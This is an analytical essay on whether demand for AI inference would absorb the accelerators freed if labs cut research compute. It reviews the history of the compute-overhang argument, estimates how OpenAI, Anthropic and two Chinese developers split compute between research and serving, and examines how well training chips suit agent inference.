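# Would inference demand absorb the compute freed by a cut in AI training investment?

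## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, spend heavily on specialised chips. They use them to build new models, which people loosely call training, and to run finished models for users, which is inference. If the companies cut back on training, the chips would still be there. Some writers on AI safety expect that the unwanted chips would become cheap, and that somebody could then train a much larger model than they could otherwise have afforded. A stock of chips that cheap is a compute overhang. The obvious reply is that users want more inference than they can get, so inference would take up the chips before their price fell far.

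### What the chips do and who pays for them

The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Analysts add up the different kinds in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running in data centers.

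A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, accelerators run examples through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters to reduce it. They repeat this an enormous number of times, with thousands of accelerators working on the same model and constantly exchanging results. In inference, the parameters stay fixed, and the accelerators compute a response to a user's request piece by piece. A small group of accelerators can hold a whole copy of the model and work without the others. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' 2023 post *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs and could run it on about eight.

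The run that produces a released model, the final training run, is only a small part of what labs do with chips when they are not serving customers. They also run experiments, generate data, and do reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the lab adjusts it toward the attempts that succeed. All of this together is research compute, and a "cut in training" here means a cut in research compute as a whole. (Data generation and reinforcement learning involve running a model too, so strictly speaking a lab does a good deal of inference inside its research. The inference that might take up spare chips is the kind that users and customers pay for, also known as serving.)

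*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a lab that divides its compute between customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. These uses compete for the same chips, so a chip freed from one becomes available to the others.

Most of the chips do not belong to the best-known labs. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI, whereas Google and Meta mostly own what they use. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta roughly a tenth. Their AI labs get only part of this, because about half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business and both companies run large systems that choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five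 best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world total.

What happens after a cut depends partly on whether a lab rents or owns its chips. A lab that rents will return them when its contract ends, and the cloud company will then have to find another customer. Until then, a lab with a take-or-pay contract has to pay whether or not it uses the chips, so it has a reason to find some use for them itself. A lab that owns its chips can move them from research to serving without a rental transaction. The market rental price still affects that decision, at least for a company like Google, which could rent the same chips to someone else.

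### Where the overhang idea comes from

The idea predates the current AI industry and began as a claim about running AI systems. In 2010 Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave a talk, which Sandberg summarised in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010). If hardware is what holds back human-level AI, the first such system will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford, leaving little for more copies. If the missing piece is software, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the right ideas, and once they find them there will be enough of it to run many copies, or very fast ones, straight away. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and thought it could make the arrival of advanced AI sudden.

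Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, used "computing overhang" in the same way, for cheap computing power that is available before the software is. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) similarly defines an overhang as large quantities of hardware that people can divert to running powerful AI as soon as the software exists. On that definition, a chip in use for something else still counts toward the overhang, because people can divert it.

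By 2023 people were mostly using the term about training. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave "less of a compute overhang" as a reason to prefer that advanced AI come sooner. The same idea became a standard objection to pausing AI development, which thousands of people had asked for in an open letter. Scott Alexander describes the objection in *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI. A pause might slightly slow the invention of better methods, but it would not slow the improvement of chips. When the pause ended, every company would rush to use the better chips, and several months of gradual progress would arrive as one jump. Alexander thought the jump would be more dangerous than gradual progress because developers would have had no chance to find and fix problems in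 the intermediate systems. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2024 reply, does not deny that a rebound could happen. It argues that the rebound would have to be very fast to cancel out the time gained by the pause, and that nobody should assume this without checking.

Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) reported in *Taboo "compute overhang"* that friends he asked gave different definitions of the term. He suggested that people either drop it or use it for the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. In *Cruxes for overhang* he compared two simple models of what would follow a pause in training. In one, a lab that resumes training catches up with the level it would have reached anyway. In the other, it resumes at the old rate, so a one-year pause leaves it a year behind. He expected the truth to lie somewhere in between, partly because labs learn from each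 large run how to do the next one. He also noted in parentheses that a fall in the cost of compute could let labs scale up quickly, but set that case aside because it had nothing to do with labs stopping and restarting.

Gan's model shows how strong the effect of a pause can be when compute keeps growing regardless. In his scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months, and the lab normally gives half of it to capability research. If compute grows at rate *G*, a lab that starts τ months late can repeat the original research path with its research share multiplied by *e*^(−*G*τ). After a year's delay, that share is one eighth of its compute instead of one half. If the lab went back to using half, it would have four times the research compute it had at the same stage of the original path. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so the lab would go twice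 as fast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains a related calculation for a pause that both a leader and a follower observe, in which the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to just under 6 months after two years of it.

Models like these take the growth of compute as given. Jeffrey Heninger (2023) doubted that assumption in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* He looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by a fast catch-up, and found only the land speed record, which stalled around the Second World War and rose quickly in the 1960s once people could put jet engines in cars. One of his explanations for the lack of cases is that a pause also removes customers for the input. AI is a major market for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, so he would expect chips to improve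 more slowly with less AI development, though this holds only if nobody else wants the chips.

### The argument in steps

The version about falling investment involves cheaper chips instead of better ones. An example appears in the comments on Remmelt (2025), *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov commented that AI companies can cut spending on training and research at short notice, while the data centers that clouds have built for inference cost far more and need years of use to pay for themselves. He concluded that a slowdown would leave too many chips and make compute cheap. Remmelt agreed, and worried that the remaining research teams would have cheap compute for as long as the chips lasted, which he put at three years or more.

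Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Labs cut their research compute.
2. Accelerators lose their use. Their owners have already paid for them and cannot send them back, so the capacity stays on the market. This is the freed compute.
3. Owners compete for tenants, and the rental price (the price of one accelerator for one hour) falls.
4. A poorer developer, or the same lab some time later, rents the cheap accelerators and trains a larger model than its money would normally have bought.
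5. AI capabilities catch up, perhaps abruptly, with where they would have been without the cut.

The objection that inference will absorb the chips applies between steps 2 and 3. If labs and cloud companies have customers they cannot fully serve, they will use accelerators freed from research to serve them, or other firms will rent the accelerators to run their own models. Owners then do not have to compete for renters, the rental price stays roughly the same, and the poorer developer in step 4 gets no discount. Absorption means that inference takes up the freed compute without a large, lasting fall in its rental price.

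Someone could accept step 3 and still reject a later step. Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy scholar at Princeton cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, accepts that a crash could leave a glut of three-year-old chips at fire-sale prices. But he does not think these chips would let newcomers challenge the big technology companies, because those companies can afford to run the latest hardware. He contrasts this with the dot-com crash, after which newcomers bought fiber-optic cable that kept working for decades. His objection is to step 4, and Stein-Perlman's doubts about catching up are an objection to step 5. Neither objection depends on how much of the freed compute inference absorbs.

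### Absorbed at what price?

Nearly every AI chip will be used at some price, because once the owner has bought it, renting it out makes sense at any rate that covers electricity and upkeep. Remmelt expects prices to fall to roughly that level after a crash. The chips might all be busy then, many of them with inference, and a developer could still rent them for a training run at a fraction of the old cost. So figures showing that data centers are full cannot settle the question. The two sides disagree about how far the price has to fall before the chips are fully used again.

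That depends on how strongly users respond to a lower price, which economists measure as price elasticity: the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. Some invented numbers show how much hangs on it. Say there are 100 accelerators, 50 for research and 50 for serving, and labs halve their research. That frees 25, and serving has to grow from 50 to 75, or by half, to take them all up. If the elasticity stays constant, the new price as a fraction of the old one is 1.5 to the power of minus one over the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, the price falls by about 18 percent. With an elasticity of 1 it falls by a third, and with 0.5 by more than half. (The real split between research and serving is a matter of evidence and would change all three figures.)

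The example also assumes constant demand. If customers would soon have wanted 75 accelerators at the old price anyway, the fall in price is temporary, and it matters how many months it lasts. A dip of a few weeks on the spot market, where people rent by the hour without a commitment, is little use to someone who needs thousands of connected accelerators for a long training run. An exact threshold would be misleading, but the price would have to stay low long enough to rent a large cluster and finish training on it.

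A fall in the price of compute has to be measured against the usual trend, because accelerators get cheaper in normal times too. By Epoch AI's figures, they give around 30 percent more computing for the money each year. If rental prices fell by a third, the same budget would buy 50 percent more compute, equal to about a year and a half of the usual hardware gains. That is a lot for a developer with a fixed budget, but much less for a frontier lab. The compute in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, mostly because labs spend more, and at that rate a 50 percent increase takes three to four months. The same discount could therefore create an overhang for a small developer and make almost no difference to a leading lab.

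### A training cut and a general crash

People often confuse two events that could free up accelerators. In the first, labs train less while business is good, either by choice or because a government requires it. A lab might conclude, for example, that bigger models no longer repay their cost. *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a compulsory version, in which a government could enforce a temporary pause on improving the most capable models by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Gan includes such a rule in his comparison as "Pause, all inference". In either version, customers keep paying, and labs have both the money and a motive to serve more of them. But a rule that sends every chip to inference does not determine the price of the extra inference.

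In the second event, a general crash, revenue and financing also fall. The Bulletin's December 2025 article describes a crash in which AI fails to earn enough to justify the investment, funding dries up, share prices collapse, and technology companies are left with underused data centers and chips. The customers expected to use the freed compute may cut back at the same time.

A bet from May 2025 illustrates the difference. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. They agreed to call it a crash if two of three things happened: OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 came in below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's came in below $400 million, or Nvidia's data center revenue dropped below $8.5 billion in any quarter. None of the criteria involves research spending, so if labs halved their training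 while their customers kept paying, Remmelt would probably lose the bet.

A fall in share prices is also different from a cut in training investment. Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AI, said in an exchange with a reader that AI stocks could crash without investment falling much, because the largest cloud companies have other steady income. He found this less plausible than he once had, since more of the investment now relies on debt. He added that past spending has already "baked in" a lot of growth in compute, so if companies cut their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centers), the effect might take a couple of years to show. New accelerators would keep arriving in the meantime, and inference would have to absorb these as well as the ones research had given up.

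The first kind of event can also turn into the second. Another commenter under Remmelt's post described a cycle in which model improvement slows, investors stop putting in money, labs focus on cutting costs, and models then improve even less. A training cut that began while business was good could end with customers and funding gone too.

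## How is AI compute divided between research and inference?

The invented example in the last section gave half of the accelerators to research and half to serving. Most developers whose spending analysts can estimate devote a larger share to research. Developers do not publish regular accounts of how they use their accelerators, so the evidence consists of press reports about their finances, filings that companies make before going public, and analysts' estimates based on these. The table covers four developers, including MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

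| Developer | Period | Research compute | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | about 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under $3 billion | over half |
| MiniMax | first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
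| Z.ai | first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

### OpenAI

The OpenAI figures are rough. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the company's research compute in 2024 at about $5 billion. OpenAI's reported cloud bill for that year was $6.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which leaves about $1.8 billion for inference. The bill reached $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes that year's split as roughly even, and the table halves the bill.

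Two newsletters provide a partial check. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion, from audited accounts that Ed Zitron first reported. aiafterhours, in *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, gives a gross margin of 33 percent. The cost of providing the service would be the other 67 percent of revenue, or about $8.8 billion. That is 54 percent of the cloud bill, although it may include some things besides compute.

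But aiafterhours also puts OpenAI's training costs for the year at $13 billion to $25 billion, depending on how one counts. The low figure is four fifths of the cloud bill, and the high figure exceeds it. The higher counts presumably include other research expenses, such as salaries, so treating them as compute spending would wrongly suggest that OpenAI did almost no inference.

### Anthropic

Epoch AI based its estimates for Anthropic on reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet. The company reportedly spent $4.1 billion training models in 2025 and had a gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of about $4.5 billion. The other 60 percent of revenue, about $2.7 billion, would be the cost of inference. The reported figures were near-final, unaudited projections, and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

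The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, ahead of a planned stock-market listing, allows a check on the total. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, puts compute and infrastructure expense at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. It puts revenue at $2.5 billion for those months and $4.6 billion for the whole year, which leaves about $2.0 billion for the last quarter. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic earned just under 70 cents per dollar of compute in that quarter, which implies a compute expense of about $3.0 billion. The total for the year is then about $7.3 billion, some 8 percent more than the sum of the two figures in the table. That is close enough to trust the table's total, but these figures can't check how it is split between research and inference.

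Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports an estimate that less than a third of this, or less than $3.0 billion, went to serving customers. The 85 percent margin cited in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* is consistent with that estimate if it means revenue less the cost of serving. Serving would then have cost 15 percent of $16.3 billion in revenue, or about $2.4 billion, which is 27 percent of the compute expense.

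Research took at least half of the bill, and at most about 73 percent if the 27 percent for serving is right. Its share could be below 73 percent because the bill includes infrastructure as well as compute, and could also cover free users, the company's own use of its models, or capacity held in reserve.

Reports on the prospectus often quote Anthropic's "compute efficiency", which was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This is revenue divided by total compute spending, including research. It can rise because serving becomes more profitable or because research spending grows more slowly than revenue, so it doesn't show how compute is divided between research and inference.

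Anthropic's revenue in those six months of 2026 was 3.6 times its revenue in all of 2025, but it spent about the same amount on serving, between $2.4 billion and $3.0 billion compared with $2.7 billion in 2025. Per month, revenue rose about sevenfold while the cost of serving roughly doubled. Revenue growth is therefore a poor measure of how many extra chips customers need.

The split between research and serving also affects how much customer demand would have to grow to absorb a cut in research. Suppose research took 60 percent of Anthropic's compute bill and serving customers took 30 percent. If Anthropic halved its research, it would free as much compute as it was using to serve all its customers. It would have to double its serving to use the freed compute itself, or find someone else to take the chips.

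### Two smaller developers

MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they listed, so their figures are better documented than those of the larger labs. Both spent far more on research compute than they earned in revenue. According to Epoch AI's figures from the listing documents, MiniMax earned $53 million over nine months and spent $142 million on research compute, while Z.ai earned $27 million over six months and spent $183 million. Z.ai's research figure may be slightly low because it covers fees to outside compute providers but not any equipment the company owned.

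These companies could not absorb their own freed compute. If Z.ai had halved its research, it would have freed about ten times the compute it used for inference. But the amounts are small. Anthropic spent about eleven times as much per month on research in 2025 as Z.ai did in the first half of that year. Other firms could take up Z.ai's chips with little effect on the market, but that would be harder with Anthropic's.

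### How much goes to final training runs?

Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6 percent of research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax.

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took research spending from the listing documents and estimated the cost of the final training runs from the number of arithmetic operations used to train each released model. They divided the operations by the number one chip performs in an hour to get chip-hours, then multiplied by an hourly rental price. They assumed that the developers used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, at 15 to 35 percent of its peak speed in ordinary training and at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25 percent and $2, for example, a run of 10^24 operations needs about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Because labs pay for a model's development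 some months before releasing it, Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released about one quarter later.

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu could only place its training cost between $5 million and $51 million, and their middle estimate of $18 million is about 40 percent of everything MiniMax spent on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2 percent. The true share for its other models is probably higher, because Denain and Wu removed the cost of training Hailuo but could not remove the cost of the research that went into it.

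These are shares of spending, and shares of computation would be different. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and chips sit idle between tests. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Spending is the better guide to how much compute a cut would free, because a chip waiting for the next experiment is unavailable to anyone else.

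OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, or 7 percent of its cloud bill, so cancelling all of them and leaving the rest of its research alone would have freed very little compute. A cut large enough to affect the market would have to reduce experiments, data generation and trial models.

The small share of the research budget that goes to final training runs also matters for the poorer developer in the overhang argument. Denain and Wu note that a company that already knows which methods work can skip much of the experimenting and could reproduce a leading lab's results for a fraction of the original cost. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, a tenth of the research budget would pay for all the final runs. A fairly modest stock of cheap chips could therefore be enough for such a company.

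It is unclear whether followers spend a larger share of their money on final runs than leaders do, as the theory predicts. MiniMax's share is larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the estimates have wide margins of error.

### What the other accelerators do

The leading labs are only part of the market. Epoch AI's middle estimates for the end of 2025 total 6.1 million H100e across five labs: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI.

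The quality of these numbers varies. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into a chip count using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI also estimated the count from OpenAI's cloud bill and rental prices and got 1.64 million, which is close to the first estimate.

For Anthropic, by contrast, Epoch AI relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Because OpenAI had an obvious interest in the comparison, Epoch AI widened the range. The estimate for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because Epoch AI had to guess how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

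The five labs' 6.1 million H100e can be converted to a share only with an estimate of how many accelerators were in operation, which depends on how long new ones take to install. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware and start earning from it. Epoch AI reports that this had fallen to weeks by late 2025, though chipmakers may record a sale well before a cloud company receives the hardware. The earlier figure of 16 million H100e in operation assumes a three-month lag from sale to operation, which gives the five labs 38 percent. If the lag is six months, only 12 million were in operation and the labs had 51 percent.

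Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest but names the likely users. The recommender systems behind social media feeds and advertising take a large part. Outside estimates put them at about half of Meta's accelerators in mid-2025, before the company shifted towards its frontier lab. Other likely users include smaller language model developers, companies that serve open-weight models (whose parameters are published for anyone to run), and firms working on images, video, biology and robotics.

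Google's cloud business runs the Gemini models for business customers and rents chips to outside companies, including Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which may add up to 5 percent of the world total.

A cloud company's customers decide whether the chips they rent train models or answer requests, so the mix of training and inference in its data centers largely follows its customers' mix. CoreWeave, for example, has rented accelerators to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

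Much of the work outside the five labs is probably inference. A recommender system ranks posts for an enormous number of visits every day, and a company that serves someone else's open-weight model has little research to do. But companies also have to train their recommender systems, and small model developers can, like Z.ai, do hardly any inference.

### Why other estimates put inference at two thirds

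Analysts who look at the whole market often say that about two thirds of AI compute goes to inference, while the lab accounts show half or less. Both can be right, mainly because they cover different sets of chips.

Suppose 14 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, halfway between Epoch AI's two cases. The five labs then had 44 percent of the world's compute. If they devoted 55 percent of their compute to research, that was 24 percent of the world total. If everybody else devoted a fifth of theirs to research, an illustrative figure not based on a survey, that adds 11 percent. Research would then use 35 percent of the world's compute and inference 65 percent, even though every leading lab uses at least as much compute for research as for serving.

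Measuring compute in dollars can also give a different result from measuring it in chips. Anthropic's reported cloud bill in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's, yet an estimate in OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's power capacity at the end of the year at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or may pay less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI pays for Nvidia's.

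A single lab can also pay different prices for its compute. Anthropic's margin fell in the third quarter of 2026, and Sacra reports that the company mainly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, about half of that quarter's bill. If a lab rents such capacity to serve a surge in customer demand, inference makes up a larger share of its compute spending than of its chips.

Labs' compute figures also differ in which chips they cover. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models to their customers, so its figures include them. Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI models, so its figures exclude them. Epoch AI thinks they may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. If OpenAI had 100 chips with 50 on inference, adding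 25 of Microsoft's would raise the inference share from 50 percent to 60 percent (75 of 125).

Free users are another source of disagreement. OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing. A company could count the cost of serving them as cost of sales or as marketing. Estimates of inference spending based on gross margin, such as Epoch AI's for Anthropic, leave out any inference costs the company records outside cost of sales.

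Labs also run inference within their own research, to generate data and for reinforcement learning. Based on what the chips compute, this work is inference, but labs' accounts count it as research. If a third of OpenAI's research compute in 2025 had gone to such work (an invented figure), counting it as inference would put inference at two thirds of total compute, where the accounts show an even split between research and inference. The accounts are the better guide to how much compute a cut in research would free, because the cut would also reduce the inference done for that research.

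### How much could a cut free?

The same numbers give an upper limit for the freed compute. The five labs had about 44 percent of the accelerators in operation, and research took perhaps 55 percent of their compute, a figure between OpenAI's half and Anthropic's 60 percent in 2025. If all five labs stopped all research at once, they would free about 24 percent of the world's AI compute (0.44 × 0.55).

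With the larger world fleet and an even split, the result is 0.38 × 0.5, or 19 percent. With the smaller fleet and two thirds for research, it is 0.51 × 0.67, or 34 percent. The research share is the less certain input because Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX have about half of the five labs' compute, and the 55 percent used for them is extrapolated from OpenAI and Anthropic. The calculation also leaves out smaller developers. If they stopped their research too, the total would rise to about 35 percent, assuming everybody outside the five labs spends a fifth of their compute on research.

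The one-quarter figure is for the end of 2025, and the share has probably risen since. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It has also signed for hundreds of billions of dollars of future capacity. In May, Epoch AI expected the two companies to quadruple their compute in 2026 while the world total roughly tripled. If that happened and the other three labs kept their share, the five would now have about half of the world's compute and would use about 28 percent of the world total for research.

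If the five labs halved their research instead of stopping it completely, they would free about 12 percent of world compute. To absorb it, inference worldwide would have to grow from 65 percent of the total to 77 percent, an increase of about 18 percent, compared with 50 percent in the invented example in the last section. The rental price would fall by about 8 percent with a price elasticity of 2, 16 percent with an elasticity of 1, and 29 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. These estimates assume, as before, that demand doesn't grow except in response to the lower price, and also that any chip a lab stops using for research can be used for inference immediately.

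## Can chips bought for training serve users?

A chip that a lab no longer needs for research can serve users only if it is good enough at inference. Most accelerators can run inference. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) noted in January that GPUs and TPUs were popular for both training and inference, and that nobody had yet designed a chip solely for running language models. Google announced one a few months later. But training and inference strain different parts of a chip, so an old chip that still trains models reasonably well can be very poor at running AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks by calling tools and reading the results.

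### What each job needs from the hardware

Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, depends mostly on how fast chips do arithmetic. Accelerators process many thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at a time, so they use each parameter many times after loading it from memory. A training cluster also needs fast links between its many thousands of chips, because one slow connection can delay all of them when they exchange results.

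Inference has two phases. In prefill, accelerators read the prompt, all of it at once, and the work resembles training. In decode, they write the answer one token at a time, and they have to load the parameters from memory again for each token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains the consequence with the roofline model, a formula for the speed a chip can reach:

speed = the smaller of *P* and *B* × *I*

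Here *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, *B* is its memory bandwidth (how much data it can move from memory each second), and *I* is the number of operations the job performs for each byte it moves.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for a rack of 72 GB200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. Each second, the rack can perform up to 720,000 trillion low-precision operations and move up to 576 terabytes of data. A job must therefore perform at least 1,250 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. A parameter stored in four bits takes up half a byte, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per token. Writing an answer for a single user thus takes about 4 operations per byte, leaving more than 99 percent of the rack's arithmetic capacity unused. Reading an 8,000-token prompt uses each parameter 8,000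 times, or 32,000 operations per byte.

These numbers are for a simple model that uses every parameter for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which narrows the gap. For the model Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation as prefill.

Operators reduce the waste by serving many users together, so that the chip loads the parameters once for all of them. *SPAD* (2025) found that with a large enough batch, decode can even be limited by arithmetic speed. But each user also has a key-value cache, which the chip can't share among them. The cache holds numbers (the keys and values) that the model computes for every token in the conversation and uses to write later tokens. The chip stores them so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. The cache grows with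 the conversation, and the chip has to read all of it to write the next token.

### One long session on old and new chips

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB at four bits each. Epoch AI estimates that the model's cache takes up about 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, or 35 KB per token.

AgentX, an agent benchmark from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, replays real coding sessions. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, reports that the median request in its first dataset had about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. On Kimi K2.6, the cache for a request of that size is 142,000 tokens × 35 KB per token, or about 5 GB.

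An H100 has 80 GB of memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so a single one can't run the model. The table shows how many sessions fit in larger machines once the parameters are loaded. It leaves out the smaller amounts of memory that other parts of the software need.

| Hardware | Memory | Left after the parameters | Sessions that fit | Sessions per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
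| One H100 | 80 GB | none | 0 | 0 |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 140 GB | 28 | 3.5 |
| Rack of 72 GB200s | 13.4 TB | 12.9 TB | about 2,600 | 36 |
| Rack of 72 GB300s | 20.7 TB | 20.2 TB | about 4,000 | 56 |

A GB300, the later Blackwell chip with more memory, has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but holds 16 times as many sessions. Most of the difference comes from the memory taken up by the model's parameters. A server with eight H100s uses 78 percent of its memory to store a copy of the model, while a GB300 rack uses 2 percent because its 72 chips share one copy.

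The chips also have to read all this data fast enough. If all 28 sessions on the H100 server were generating text at once, the server would have to read its full 640 GB of memory each time it produced one token for every user. Its eight chips can read 26.8 TB per second in total, so each user would get about 42 tokens per second. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 benchmark runs and found that real systems achieved only about 30 percent of the rated bandwidth, which lowers the speed to about 13 tokens per second. Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, makes decoding about three times as fast, which would just bring the server up to that speed.

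Benchmarks show an even larger gap between the generations. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 for an H200, the H100's larger-memory successor. (The test did not use Kimi K2.6, so the close match with the 56 in the table is a coincidence.) Nvidia claims up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt for GB300 racks over H200 servers on AgentX, using a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and says the advantage grows with model size, as expected from the memory arithmetic. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would take three H100 servers just to hold one copy at four bits.

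Old chips can serve many more users at once when conversations are short. An H100 server that holds 28 agent sessions could hold about 500 chats of 8,000 tokens each. Newer hardware also slows down as context grows. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Smaller models also fit more easily, so freed H100s could serve many customers who aren't running a frontier agent.

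Operators can get more out of chips with too little memory by running prefill on chips with fast arithmetic and decode on others with fast memory. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) describes such systems, including one that pairs H100s with A100s, the previous generation.

Operators can also move idle caches to cheaper storage. SemiAnalysis describes long agent sessions as forcing caches out of the chip's own memory into ordinary server memory and solid-state drives. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) summarises a test of this approach by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius. They ran 512 coding sessions for eight hours on one server with eight B300s, which are also Blackwell chips. With a shared store for caches, the server wrote 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour. Without the store, 60 percent of its prefill work was reprocessing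 text it had read earlier in the session. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so the test probably shows it at its best, but shared storage is still a concrete remedy for the main weakness of older chips.

Better software is another remedy. The company doubleAI, in *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), says its optimiser tripled the peak throughput of B200s compared with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and made them faster than every comparable published GB300 setup. This is a vendor's claim about one fairly small model. If gains like that are common, though, a chip's age is a less reliable guide to how well it can serve users than the memory figures suggest. (They would also mean that the same customer demand needs fewer chips, and inference would take longer to absorb a surplus.)

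### Research that already runs as inference

Some of the chips labs use for research are easy to convert to serving users because they already run inference, to generate data and for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks using the same prefill and decode as when it answers a customer, often with the same long contexts and tool calls. Only the parameter update is training, and it happens between rounds of attempts or on other chips.

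A lab could switch the chips that run these attempts to serving customers simply by loading a released model and sending the chips user traffic, since it would already have the serving software. Labs don't publish how much of their research compute goes to this kind of work, so the share that could be switched is unknown. It's probably large, because final training runs, which most need a huge, tightly connected cluster, are a small part of research compute, and many experiments are small training jobs that don't need special hardware either.

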